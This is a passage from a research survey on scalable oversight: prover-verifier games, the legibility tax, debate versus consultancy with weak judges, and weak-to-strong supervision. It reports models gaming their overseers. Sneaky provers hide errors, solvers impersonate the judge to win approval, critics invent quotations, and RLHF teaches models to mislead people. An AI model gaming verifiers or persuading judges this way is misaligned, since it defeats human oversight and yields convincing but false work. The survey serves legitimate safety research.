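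Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected essentially all the false ones. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim. Its training had never required it to check anything, so the pair could use any message to mean "yes", as in the private codes of the communication games.

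### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to school mathematics, where the prover writes out a whole solution. One large model from the GPT-4 family plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the *helpful* prover's solutions should be correct and the *sneaky* prover's incorrect.

Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, between 0 and 1, and let c be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Completeness now means that every solution from the helpful prover has c = 1 and v = 1. Soundness means that v = 0 for every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write. If h is a helpful solution and s a sneaky one, the two sides of the game are

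verifier's loss = ½ × average of ℓ(v(h), c(h)) + ½ × average of ℓ(v(s), c(s))

prover's reward = ½ × average of r(v(h), c(h)) + ½ × average of r(v(s), 1 − c(s))

The function ℓ is zero when the score matches the truth and positive otherwise. The function r must always be higher for a solution that suits the prover's role than for one that doesn't, and among suitable solutions it must increase with the score. For example, r could be 1 + v for a suitable solution and 0 for an unsuitable one.

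Training takes place in rounds:

1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, at first from the starting prover and later from the provers of earlier rounds as well.
2. They train a fresh verifier to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. They train a fresh prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, using that verifier's scores and a small KL penalty.
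4. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection and start again from the original models.

Each new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones. The prover and verifier train on separate halves of the problems, so neither can benefit from practising on the other's half.

The reward that worked best in practice differs from r. It starts by subtracting the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution with an above-average score earns that difference if it suits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1. Suppose the prover writes four solutions:

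| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gains nothing by being correct unless the verifier also finds the solution convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles had adopted different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover without checking the mathematics. With this reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training. With the reward in the table, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly better than chance in the last.

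OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, shows how the sneaky solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. In round 3, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. Both multiplications in round 3 are correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the steps with the problem.

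### What the theorem proves

In the game in Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1, the verifier commits first, knowing the prover will then make its best response. A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is an outcome of this game in which neither side can do better. According to the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover have completeness and soundness if and only if they belong to such an equilibrium.

The argument for soundness is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero. If the sneaky prover were writing a solution that scored zero, it could get a higher reward by switching to this one, so it would not be making its best response. If it were already writing this one, the verifier would have a positive loss, although a perfect verifier would have none. Neither case is an equilibrium. Completeness holds because the helpful prover always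 gets a higher reward from a correct solution than from an incorrect one, so it writes a correct one, and the verifier must give that solution a score of 1 to keep its loss at zero.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but a language model can follow only some of these rules and chooses its words partly at random. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The reward used in training also breaks the condition that a suitable solution always earns more than an unsuitable one, since both can earn −1.

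The most important assumption for choosing a size is that the verifier can bring its loss to zero. A small verifier may be unable to, and the theorem does not specify how large it must be. The theorem also does not require the solution to be readable. A verifier that could solve every problem on its own could check only the final answer, so a helpful prover could satisfy it by writing just an answer, such as "45".

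### The comparison of sizes

The capability gap made little difference to training over a fairly wide range:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Training | Evidence about readability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (1/10,000) | Unstable, with weak provers | Poor sample solutions; no human test |
| 10⁻³ (1/1,000) | Workable | Main human test |
| Above 10⁻³, up to 10⁻¹·⁸ (about 1/63) | Much the same as at 10⁻³ | No human test |
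| 10⁰ (equal) | Strong provers, but verifiers did not become more robust | Poor sample solutions; flawed pilot test |

A verifier that cannot follow the mathematics evidently does not force the prover to explain it. With the smallest verifier, the prover's answer to the question about Shawna's father began with repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions". It then gave Aliya's age as 3 dollars and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

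Kirchner and colleagues suggest that verification may be impossible below a certain level of ability. They think the equal-sized verifier has more trouble becoming robust because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this problem, in which one model both writes responses and judges them. Such a model may judge too favourably the responses it most readily produces. In that study, the model came to approve almost everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points. But its two jobs shared parameters, so training could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. Training Kirchner and colleagues' prover could not do this, because their verifier was a separate model.

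A verifier as large as the prover may also often be able to work out the answer for itself. It would then need the written steps less, so missing or confused steps would lower the prover's reward only slightly. A designer could test this by giving the verifier only the question and the final answer, but Kirchner and colleagues do not report such a test.

They also caution that unsuitable training settings might explain the failures at both extremes. The main setting they tuned was the share of solutions taken from each earlier round. They tuned it only for the 10⁻³ verifier and used the same value for the other sizes, which gave that verifier an advantage. No one has tested relative sizes between 1/63 and 1 with this reward, so the upper limit could be anywhere in that range.

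Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, using three different rewards. Attacks on the verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute succeeded within 8,000 training steps only in round 0. The verifier with 1/1,000 remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. The test favours the larger verifier only against these attacks, and it doesn't show whether people could read the resulting solutions more easily.

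### What people could check in 45 seconds

The only provers included in the main human test were those trained with the 10⁻³ verifier. The test also used solutions from the starting model and from a model trained only for correctness. Seventy-five contractors judged whether solutions were valid, with at most 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements and left out four contractors who did no better than chance. The instructions asked contractors to be lenient about language, so the test measured whether they could catch mistakes rather than how much they liked the writing.

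People's accuracy and speed in judging the helpful prover's solutions improved from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. According to OpenAI, when a model was trained only for correctness, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

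The small verifier therefore seems to have kept solutions from becoming less legible, but it did not make them easier to check than they were at the start. The wording did become more explicit: for the problem about Shawna's father, the starting model gave two bare calculations, while the helpful prover restated each relationship before using it.

The comparison with correctness-only training also depends on when that training stops. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have chosen an earlier version of the correctness-only model, with lower accuracy but more legible solutions. A fairer comparison would use models that solve the same share of problems.

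Three other human results come from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors judged solutions in order of round over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. In this pilot, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds. The pilot was also the only human test of solutions written for an equal-sized verifier, and of solutions from a prover whose reward was just the verifier's score.

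### Why the verifier's score is not enough

A fixed verifier can stop being useful well before the scores it gives stop rising. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a model against a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that stayed fixed during training. After about 450 rounds of updates, the verifier's scores diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgement of the same answers. The model had learned to pass the verifier by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text.

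Retraining the verifier helps with this. In a small experiment, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) repeatedly let a verifier choose 32 programs out of 512 and ran them to see whether they worked. When the verifier was retrained on the results, the true score of its choices rose from 0.154 to 0.306 over ten rounds. The score fell to 0.125 with a frozen verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried retraining without separate roles. The prover's reward was the verifier's score, r = v, regardless of whether the solution was correct. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and the next verifier trained on a balanced sample of the correct and incorrect ones. The prover generally took longer to exploit the verifier in later rounds. Verifiers with between 1/330 and 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited more than smaller ones and the equal-sized one, so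 a middle range did best under this reward too.

However, people were not significantly better at judging the solutions after three rounds of this training. That result comes from the flawed pilot and a 10⁻³ verifier, so it could reflect the weakness of the test. The reward is another plausible explanation. It gives a wrong solution as much credit as a correct one with the same score, so once the prover finds a weakness in the verifier, it can stop solving the problem. Only the next verifier's training uses the correct answers.

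With separate helpful and sneaky roles, the prover's reward also depends on whether its solution is correct. The helpful prover loses reward for a convincing mistake, so it has to remain correct while becoming more convincing. The sneaky prover writes flawed solutions that closely resemble good ones, so the verifier can reject them only by checking the mathematics. When GPT-4 assessed short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds while the worst stayed clearly flawed, which suggests that the mistakes became more isolated. A verifier trained on these solutions, like a person checking them, has to distinguish a sound argument from one with a single false step.

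### The legibility tax and the translator

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. Their method kept about half of the accuracy gained by training only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% with the game and 80% without it, which implies that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

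Kirchner and colleagues thought the tax might be smaller if one model solved the problem and another explained the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a *solver* for correctness alone and then freeze it. A *translator* reads the problem and the solver's work and writes a new solution with the same answer. A sneaky version of the translator also receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier trains on solutions from both translators.

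The translator's reward is negative if it changes the solver's answer or if its solution scores no better than average. Otherwise, the reward is the solution's normalised score if the solver was right and minus that score if the solver was wrong. The translator must therefore keep a wrong answer without making it persuasive. Completeness now applies only to correct solutions, so the system can be complete without solving every problem. Kim and Lee prove a theorem similar to Kirchner and colleagues' for this version of the game.

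Their solver and translator both started as Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,024 test problems in school mathematics, they found:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The 22.3% is a less certain measure of the tax, because Kim and Lee changed several details of the original game, such as giving the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped the game in round 4. They also suggest that the prover may have done badly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

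Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is unclear how much the translation helped readers, and their own example gives reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver worked out 126 for today and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the translator's version gives 42 and 126, leaves out the addition, and states the answer as 168. The sneaky version goes through the same two steps and answers 126. Kim and Lee describe the shorter translation as getting straight to the point, but it omits the only step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. This small verifier did not force the translator to include that step.

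Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because the translator could be rewarded for an argument the solver never used. Such a translation might be enough for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right, but it would not show how the solver reached that answer.

Another way to avoid the tax is to reward one model for both accuracy and a checkable argument. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) removed the answer from a model's reasoning and asked a second model to infer it from the rest. They called the reasoning sufficient if the second model gave the same answer with and without the original question. Training only for correctness made reasoning less sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks, so the damage Kirchner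 and colleagues saw is common but not inevitable. Adding rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that affected the model's answer improved both properties while matching the accuracy of correctness-only training.

However, the reader in that study was GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers chose as a strong model, while the main speaker had 3 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues point out that reasoning can pass their test even when it omits necessary steps. The study may have found no tax partly because this reader needed little explanation.

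### Other sizes and harder problems

Kim and Lee's reproduction appears to be the only published attempt to repeat Kirchner and colleagues' game, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of sizes. Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, but saw only limited improvements in legibility. Their main verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator. This ratio can't be compared with Kirchner and colleagues' ratios, because the models came from different families and Kirchner and colleagues compared training compute rather than parameters.

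Studies that don't train models suggest that the best verifier size depends on the problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On problems of medium difficulty, verifying ability rose steadily with solving ability. Extra solving ability made little difference on easy problems, and on hard ones it helped only beyond a threshold. A verifier that works for school mathematics may therefore be far too weak for research-level problems, even if it has the same fraction of the prover's compute in both cases.

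Stronger provers also made mistakes that were harder to detect. With a strong enough prover, GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither could filter out many of the mistakes. A designer who improves the prover may need a better verifier, but a larger one will not always help, and these results don't establish a fixed ratio between prover and verifier.

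A problem's subject matters as well as its difficulty when choosing a verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used a fixed verifier to question a prover over several rounds about graduate-level science problems. This worked well in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep producing useful questions. A ratio of training compute can easily fail to reflect that knowledge.

Small differences between weak readers may matter less. When Roytburg and colleagues ranked reasoning models by how much their partial work helped a weaker model, the rankings from readers with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters correlated at 0.90. Adding a 7-billion-parameter reader gave similar rankings, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.96. A model trained against one of these readers could still learn to exploit that reader's particular weaknesses.

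Some researchers have applied related methods outside school mathematics. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, developed games with more varied interaction and tested them on a code-checking task. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searched for responses that fool the models used to score general conversation, and found that training on these responses made the scoring models more robust. Neither result settles which verifier size produces text that people can check.

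### Comparing sizes in a new task

A designer could look for a suitable size as follows:

1. Choose verifiers from one model family, including several between 1/63 and 1 of the prover's compute, where the original comparison has a gap. Keep the prover, the problems, the length limit and the KL penalty the same.
2. Before training, test each verifier on the prover's ordinary solutions at several levels of difficulty. Repeat the test with only the question and final answer, to measure how much the verifier uses the reasoning.
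3. Tune the training settings separately for each size, with the same budget, and run each size several times.
4. After every round, freeze the verifier and train new sneaky provers against it with more than one reward. Record how many steps they need to fool it.
5. Give solutions from every size to people in random order, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and a strict time limit. Include the starting model and versions of a correctness-only model that solve about as many problems as each helpful prover.
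6. Choose the size with the best combination of correct answers and human accuracy, and not the one whose verifier gives the highest scores.

The following signs are drawn partly from Kirchner and colleagues' failures and partly from what the explanations for those failures would predict:

| Measurement | Verifier may be too weak | Verifier may be too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | Close to guessing, even with the reasoning | Almost as high without the reasoning |
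| Helpful prover's accuracy | Low or unstable | High |
| Solutions with high scores | Filler, repetition or nonsense | Missing or confused steps that people struggle to check |
| Sneaky attacks | Succeed quickly in every round | Do not become harder over the rounds |

The prover's accuracy is the most useful of these for telling the two problems apart, because unreadable solutions and a verifier that stays easy to fool can occur with either.

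Some failures have little to do with the verifier's size. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model against several deliberately flawed verifiers and found that the model exploited their leniency towards behaviour it could produce. In another run, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. This can happen when a verifier gives every solution to a problem the same score, because the training method compares those solutions. When training stalls like this, the designer should check how widely the scores vary before switching to a larger or smaller verifier.

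## Training against a weak judge

A judge that cannot work out which answer is right has to rely on the arguments it reads, so a speaker trained on its verdicts is rewarded for persuading it. This can encourage clear writing, because the judge may be more likely to accept an argument it can follow. It can also encourage a confident tone, padding or invented quotations, if those win more verdicts.

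In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a capable model against a weaker judge. When the model argued alone, it soon learned to fool the judge. An opponent that criticised its solutions largely prevented this, but the opponent also learned some dubious methods.

### One adviser or two

In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In *debate*, a second speaker criticises the answer or argues for a rival one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models by debate in 2018. OpenAI's summary of the idea gives the example of a model that researches holiday destinations and recommends Alaska. A person can't easily tell whether Alaska is the best choice, but two models that disagree can narrow the dispute to simpler and simpler facts until they reach one the person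 can judge directly.

An arithmetic problem in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows how this might work. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A small model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. A larger model, acting as the judge, accepted the solution after seeing it and the question but not the correct answer.

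Suppose the judge gives eight separate verdicts, and the speaker's reward r is the share in its favour. If six verdicts accept the solution, r is 0.75, and training will probably make such solutions more common. Now an opponent adds one sentence:

> The last sum is wrong, because 5 + 8 is 13, and 13 + 28 is 41.

The judge now only has to check two additions rather than find the mistake. If it still accepts the solution in one verdict out of eight, r falls to 0.125 and the opponent earns 1 − r, or 0.875.

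The opponent would get the same reward for a false objection that convinced the judge. If the solution had correctly ended in 41, the opponent could have objected that Quincy drew 20 pictures, not 28, and a judge that didn't reread the question might have believed it. Debate improves the reward only when true objections tend to convince the judge more than false ones do.

### What trained debaters learned to write

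Kenton and colleagues used competition mathematics, which let them measure accuracy without using the correct answers in training. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both the solver and the critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
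|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers, with no judge | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy differed only slightly between runs with and without a critic. Accuracy then stayed near its peak in the runs with a critic but fell in the others, even as the judge's approval kept rising. Slower training may account for some of that stability, since the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

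Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A person could easily read the solver's comments but would learn nothing about the mathematics from them.

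With a critic, the solver stopped using most of these tricks, though it still took shortcuts in its working and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The debate prompt had stated that the judge might be less capable and that the solver's reasoning must be "exceptionally legible, robust, and easy for the judge to follow". In its best objections, the critic pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. In others, it quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. One version of the critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did so, because agreeing earned it less reward.

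Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50–150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The critiques in the main experiment are therefore short to keep length from swaying the judge, not because the judge knew enough to need only brief explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the limit could stop the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

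Making the solver write in small steps, which should make checking easier, did not stop it from exploiting the judge either. In another experiment without a critic, the solver had to divide its solution into numbered steps, each with a character limit. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the ordinary runs. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

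They also noticed that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at mathematics. One explanation they offer is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while each problem may need different mathematics. A trick that works on one problem could then work on most others.

A speaker may also know the truth but be unable to convey it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers, it learned to tell good solutions from bad ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were noisy.

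### Making the judge weaker

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. The solver fooled this judge faster. The critic relied mainly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution and false claims that the solver had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary debate, although the replies also contained capitals and accusations.

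Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing only the judge's strength and examining what the speakers write. The weaker judge led to more bluster rather than simpler or fuller explanations, which fits the pessimistic view of weak listeners. However, this description comes from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, and nobody measured how well people could follow them.

Wang compared judges of several sizes by training small models to solve school mathematics problems for them, with no critic. For a solver with 0.5 billion parameters and judges from the same model family, the results were:

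| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Solver's accuracy, before → after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but training against them did not make the solver answer more questions correctly. Rewarding this solver for correct answers produced no clear improvement either, so the judges may not be the cause. A solver with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 points when it was rewarded for correct answers, but had no detectable gain when it was trained against any of the judges.

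Judges of similar size from other model families did worse than the 7-billion-parameter judge in the table. Late in training, one accepted 76% of wrong answers and another accepted 89%. Parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of how often a judge will accept wrong answers.

The gap between solver and judge did not predict the speed of the decline either. The 0.5-billion solver had a 3-billion judge, six times its size, and the 1.5-billion solver had a 7-billion judge, about five times its size. The smaller solver fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner, even though that judge had the larger relative size advantage. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's own ability, and only one pairing had a judge smaller than the solver. As with verifiers, the result is still a reason not to choose judges by a fixed ratio.

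### When a critic helps

An opponent is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't, and only if the judge checks what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models on coding problems and visual puzzles. The judges could see the whole problem, the critic was free to agree with the proposed answer, and neither speaker was trained to win.

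On three of the five pairs, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points on a score that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally, though a simpler prompt halved the gain for one pair. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Debate made no difference on the other two pairs, where the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a designer can easily measure both problems before training begins.

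The solver's replies to the critic made no difference in that study, although replies had clearly helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Training may explain the difference. A critic that has learned to bluff gives the solver something to rebut, while an untrained critic that is free to agree is less likely to invent errors.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and picking the ones the judge liked best. On coding problems, this raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. On visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points without a critic, so a weak judge's approval is sometimes a good guide. Also selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the critics could not reason in private before writing.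 They often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to doubt the real one.

### Judges that lack the text

Most early experiments made the judge weak by withholding information. Their questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on long passages. The speakers could read a science-fiction story and quote from it, but the judge had only their arguments and quotations. Such a judge may reason as well as the speakers do, so it is more like the patient who doesn't know the doctor's terms than like a poor mathematician.

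Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human judges, and the speakers were either skilled human debaters or GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo as the speaker and both models and people as judges. Both studies made the adviser in consultancy defend the wrong answer half the time.

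| Study and speakers | Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4 did well as an adviser in the earlier study partly because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. Consultancy can therefore look safe until the adviser becomes good at arguing for wrong answers.

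Khan and colleagues tested this by varying the speakers' skill, generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model found most persuasive. More persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because greater persuasiveness strengthened the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one.

The contrast may be partly due to a judge that was too easily persuaded. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, notes that Khan and colleagues' model judge accepted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time. A later study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a judge trained to give better-calibrated probabilities and still found that stronger speakers improved the judge's accuracy only in debate.

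Much of debate's benefit in these experiments may come from showing the judge the relevant passages. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) let judges consult the story for a limited time and found that reading one argument for each answer did not help them. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. With up to five minutes per judgement, people who had the passage and selected quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

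### Judges that lack ability

A judge can be weak because it lacks information or because it can't work out the answer from the information it has. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these two weaknesses across nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and four models of different strength judged them. When the judges lacked the source text, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but reading the text themselves helped more.

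Debate did much less when the judges had the full question and lacked only skill or knowledge:

- **Gemma 7B** was more accurate without the debate.
- **GPT-3.5** gained slightly from it.
- **Gemini 1.0 Pro** showed no clear difference.
- **Gemini 1.5 Pro**, the same model as the debaters, was less accurate after reading the debate.

So only judges in the middle of the range benefited. The weakest judge probably could not use the arguments, and the strongest had little to learn from a copy of itself. But these judges read finished arguments, so the comparison shows which of them could use a debate, and doesn't show what a debater would write after training with each one.

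In the same study, an adviser chose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions that had no hidden text. The judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong, so a reward based on their verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes almost as strongly as its correct answers. In debate, the judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

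### Quotations, length and plain language

Khan and colleagues tried debates with only exact quotations from the story, only arguments, or both. Their model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, since arguments gave the dishonest debater more opportunity to mislead. The researchers kept both because people would find the combination more natural to read. The more persuasive debaters used longer and more accurate quotations, while the weaker ones sometimes made quotations up. In this case, the pressure to persuade improved the evidence, probably because a tool marked each quotation as verified or not.

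How much an argument quotes is a poor measure of how informative it is. In Michael and colleagues' study, human advisers quoted about 402 characters per round and pairs of human debaters about 362, yet judges did better with the debaters. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser, and an opponent could have supplied that evidence.

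Michael and colleagues also calculated how much the judges learned by comparing the probability they assigned to the right answer before and after each session. Doubling that probability counts as one bit. Human debates conveyed about 0.09 bits per round and consultancies about 0.01. The debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of the consultancies.

Model judges often prefer arguments just because they are longer. Khan and colleagues found that longer arguments won more often even when they were less truthful, so they asked for about 100 words and rejected anything over 150. Extra rounds did not help either. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weak judge, fell noticeably after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's held steady. A weak judge may need more explanation but be unable to handle the extra text.

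None of these early studies shows that weaker judges make speakers use simpler language. Khan and colleagues changed the judge after the debaters had written their arguments, and word limits would have hidden much of any change in length.

### Persuading people

People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but barely changed after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

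The comparison is not quite fair, because the models started with much less room to improve. The study also chose its human participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Opus had not trained on these people's verdicts, so the study doesn't show how they would fare against a debater that had learned their weaknesses.

In ordinary training on human feedback, evaluators score a model's answers, and the model learns to write answers that score well. Michael and colleagues point out that if the evaluators can't tell true answers from false ones, this trains the model to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Kenton and colleagues cite that study as showing that human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed.

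The listener in that case is a person, who may reason very well but lack the time or knowledge to check a particular answer. Training rewards whatever looks right to that person, so a clear explanation with a visible mistake may score lower than a smooth one with a hidden mistake. Simulators had a similar weakness, becoming less accurate after reading confident explanations.

People can be useful judges of their own uncertainty. Khan and colleagues discarded every debate verdict in which a person was less than 75% confident. This left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. A designer could reward a speaker only for confident verdicts, although the speaker might then learn to make people confident.

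### Learning from a weaker model's labels

*Weak-to-strong supervision* also uses a weak model to train a stronger one, but the strong model doesn't have to explain or persuade. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the supervisor.
2. Train a large model on the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes. This is the student.
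3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the copy, so the PGR is 60%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level student could recover a substantial part of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model.

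A student model can do better than its supervisor because some mistakes are hard to imitate. If a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% wrong at random, no simple rule predicts its mistakes, so a student that already understands reviews will probably learn the real distinction. If the supervisor instead gets every sarcastic review wrong, a capable student can learn to recognise sarcasm and repeat the error. A stronger student may be better at imitating such errors.

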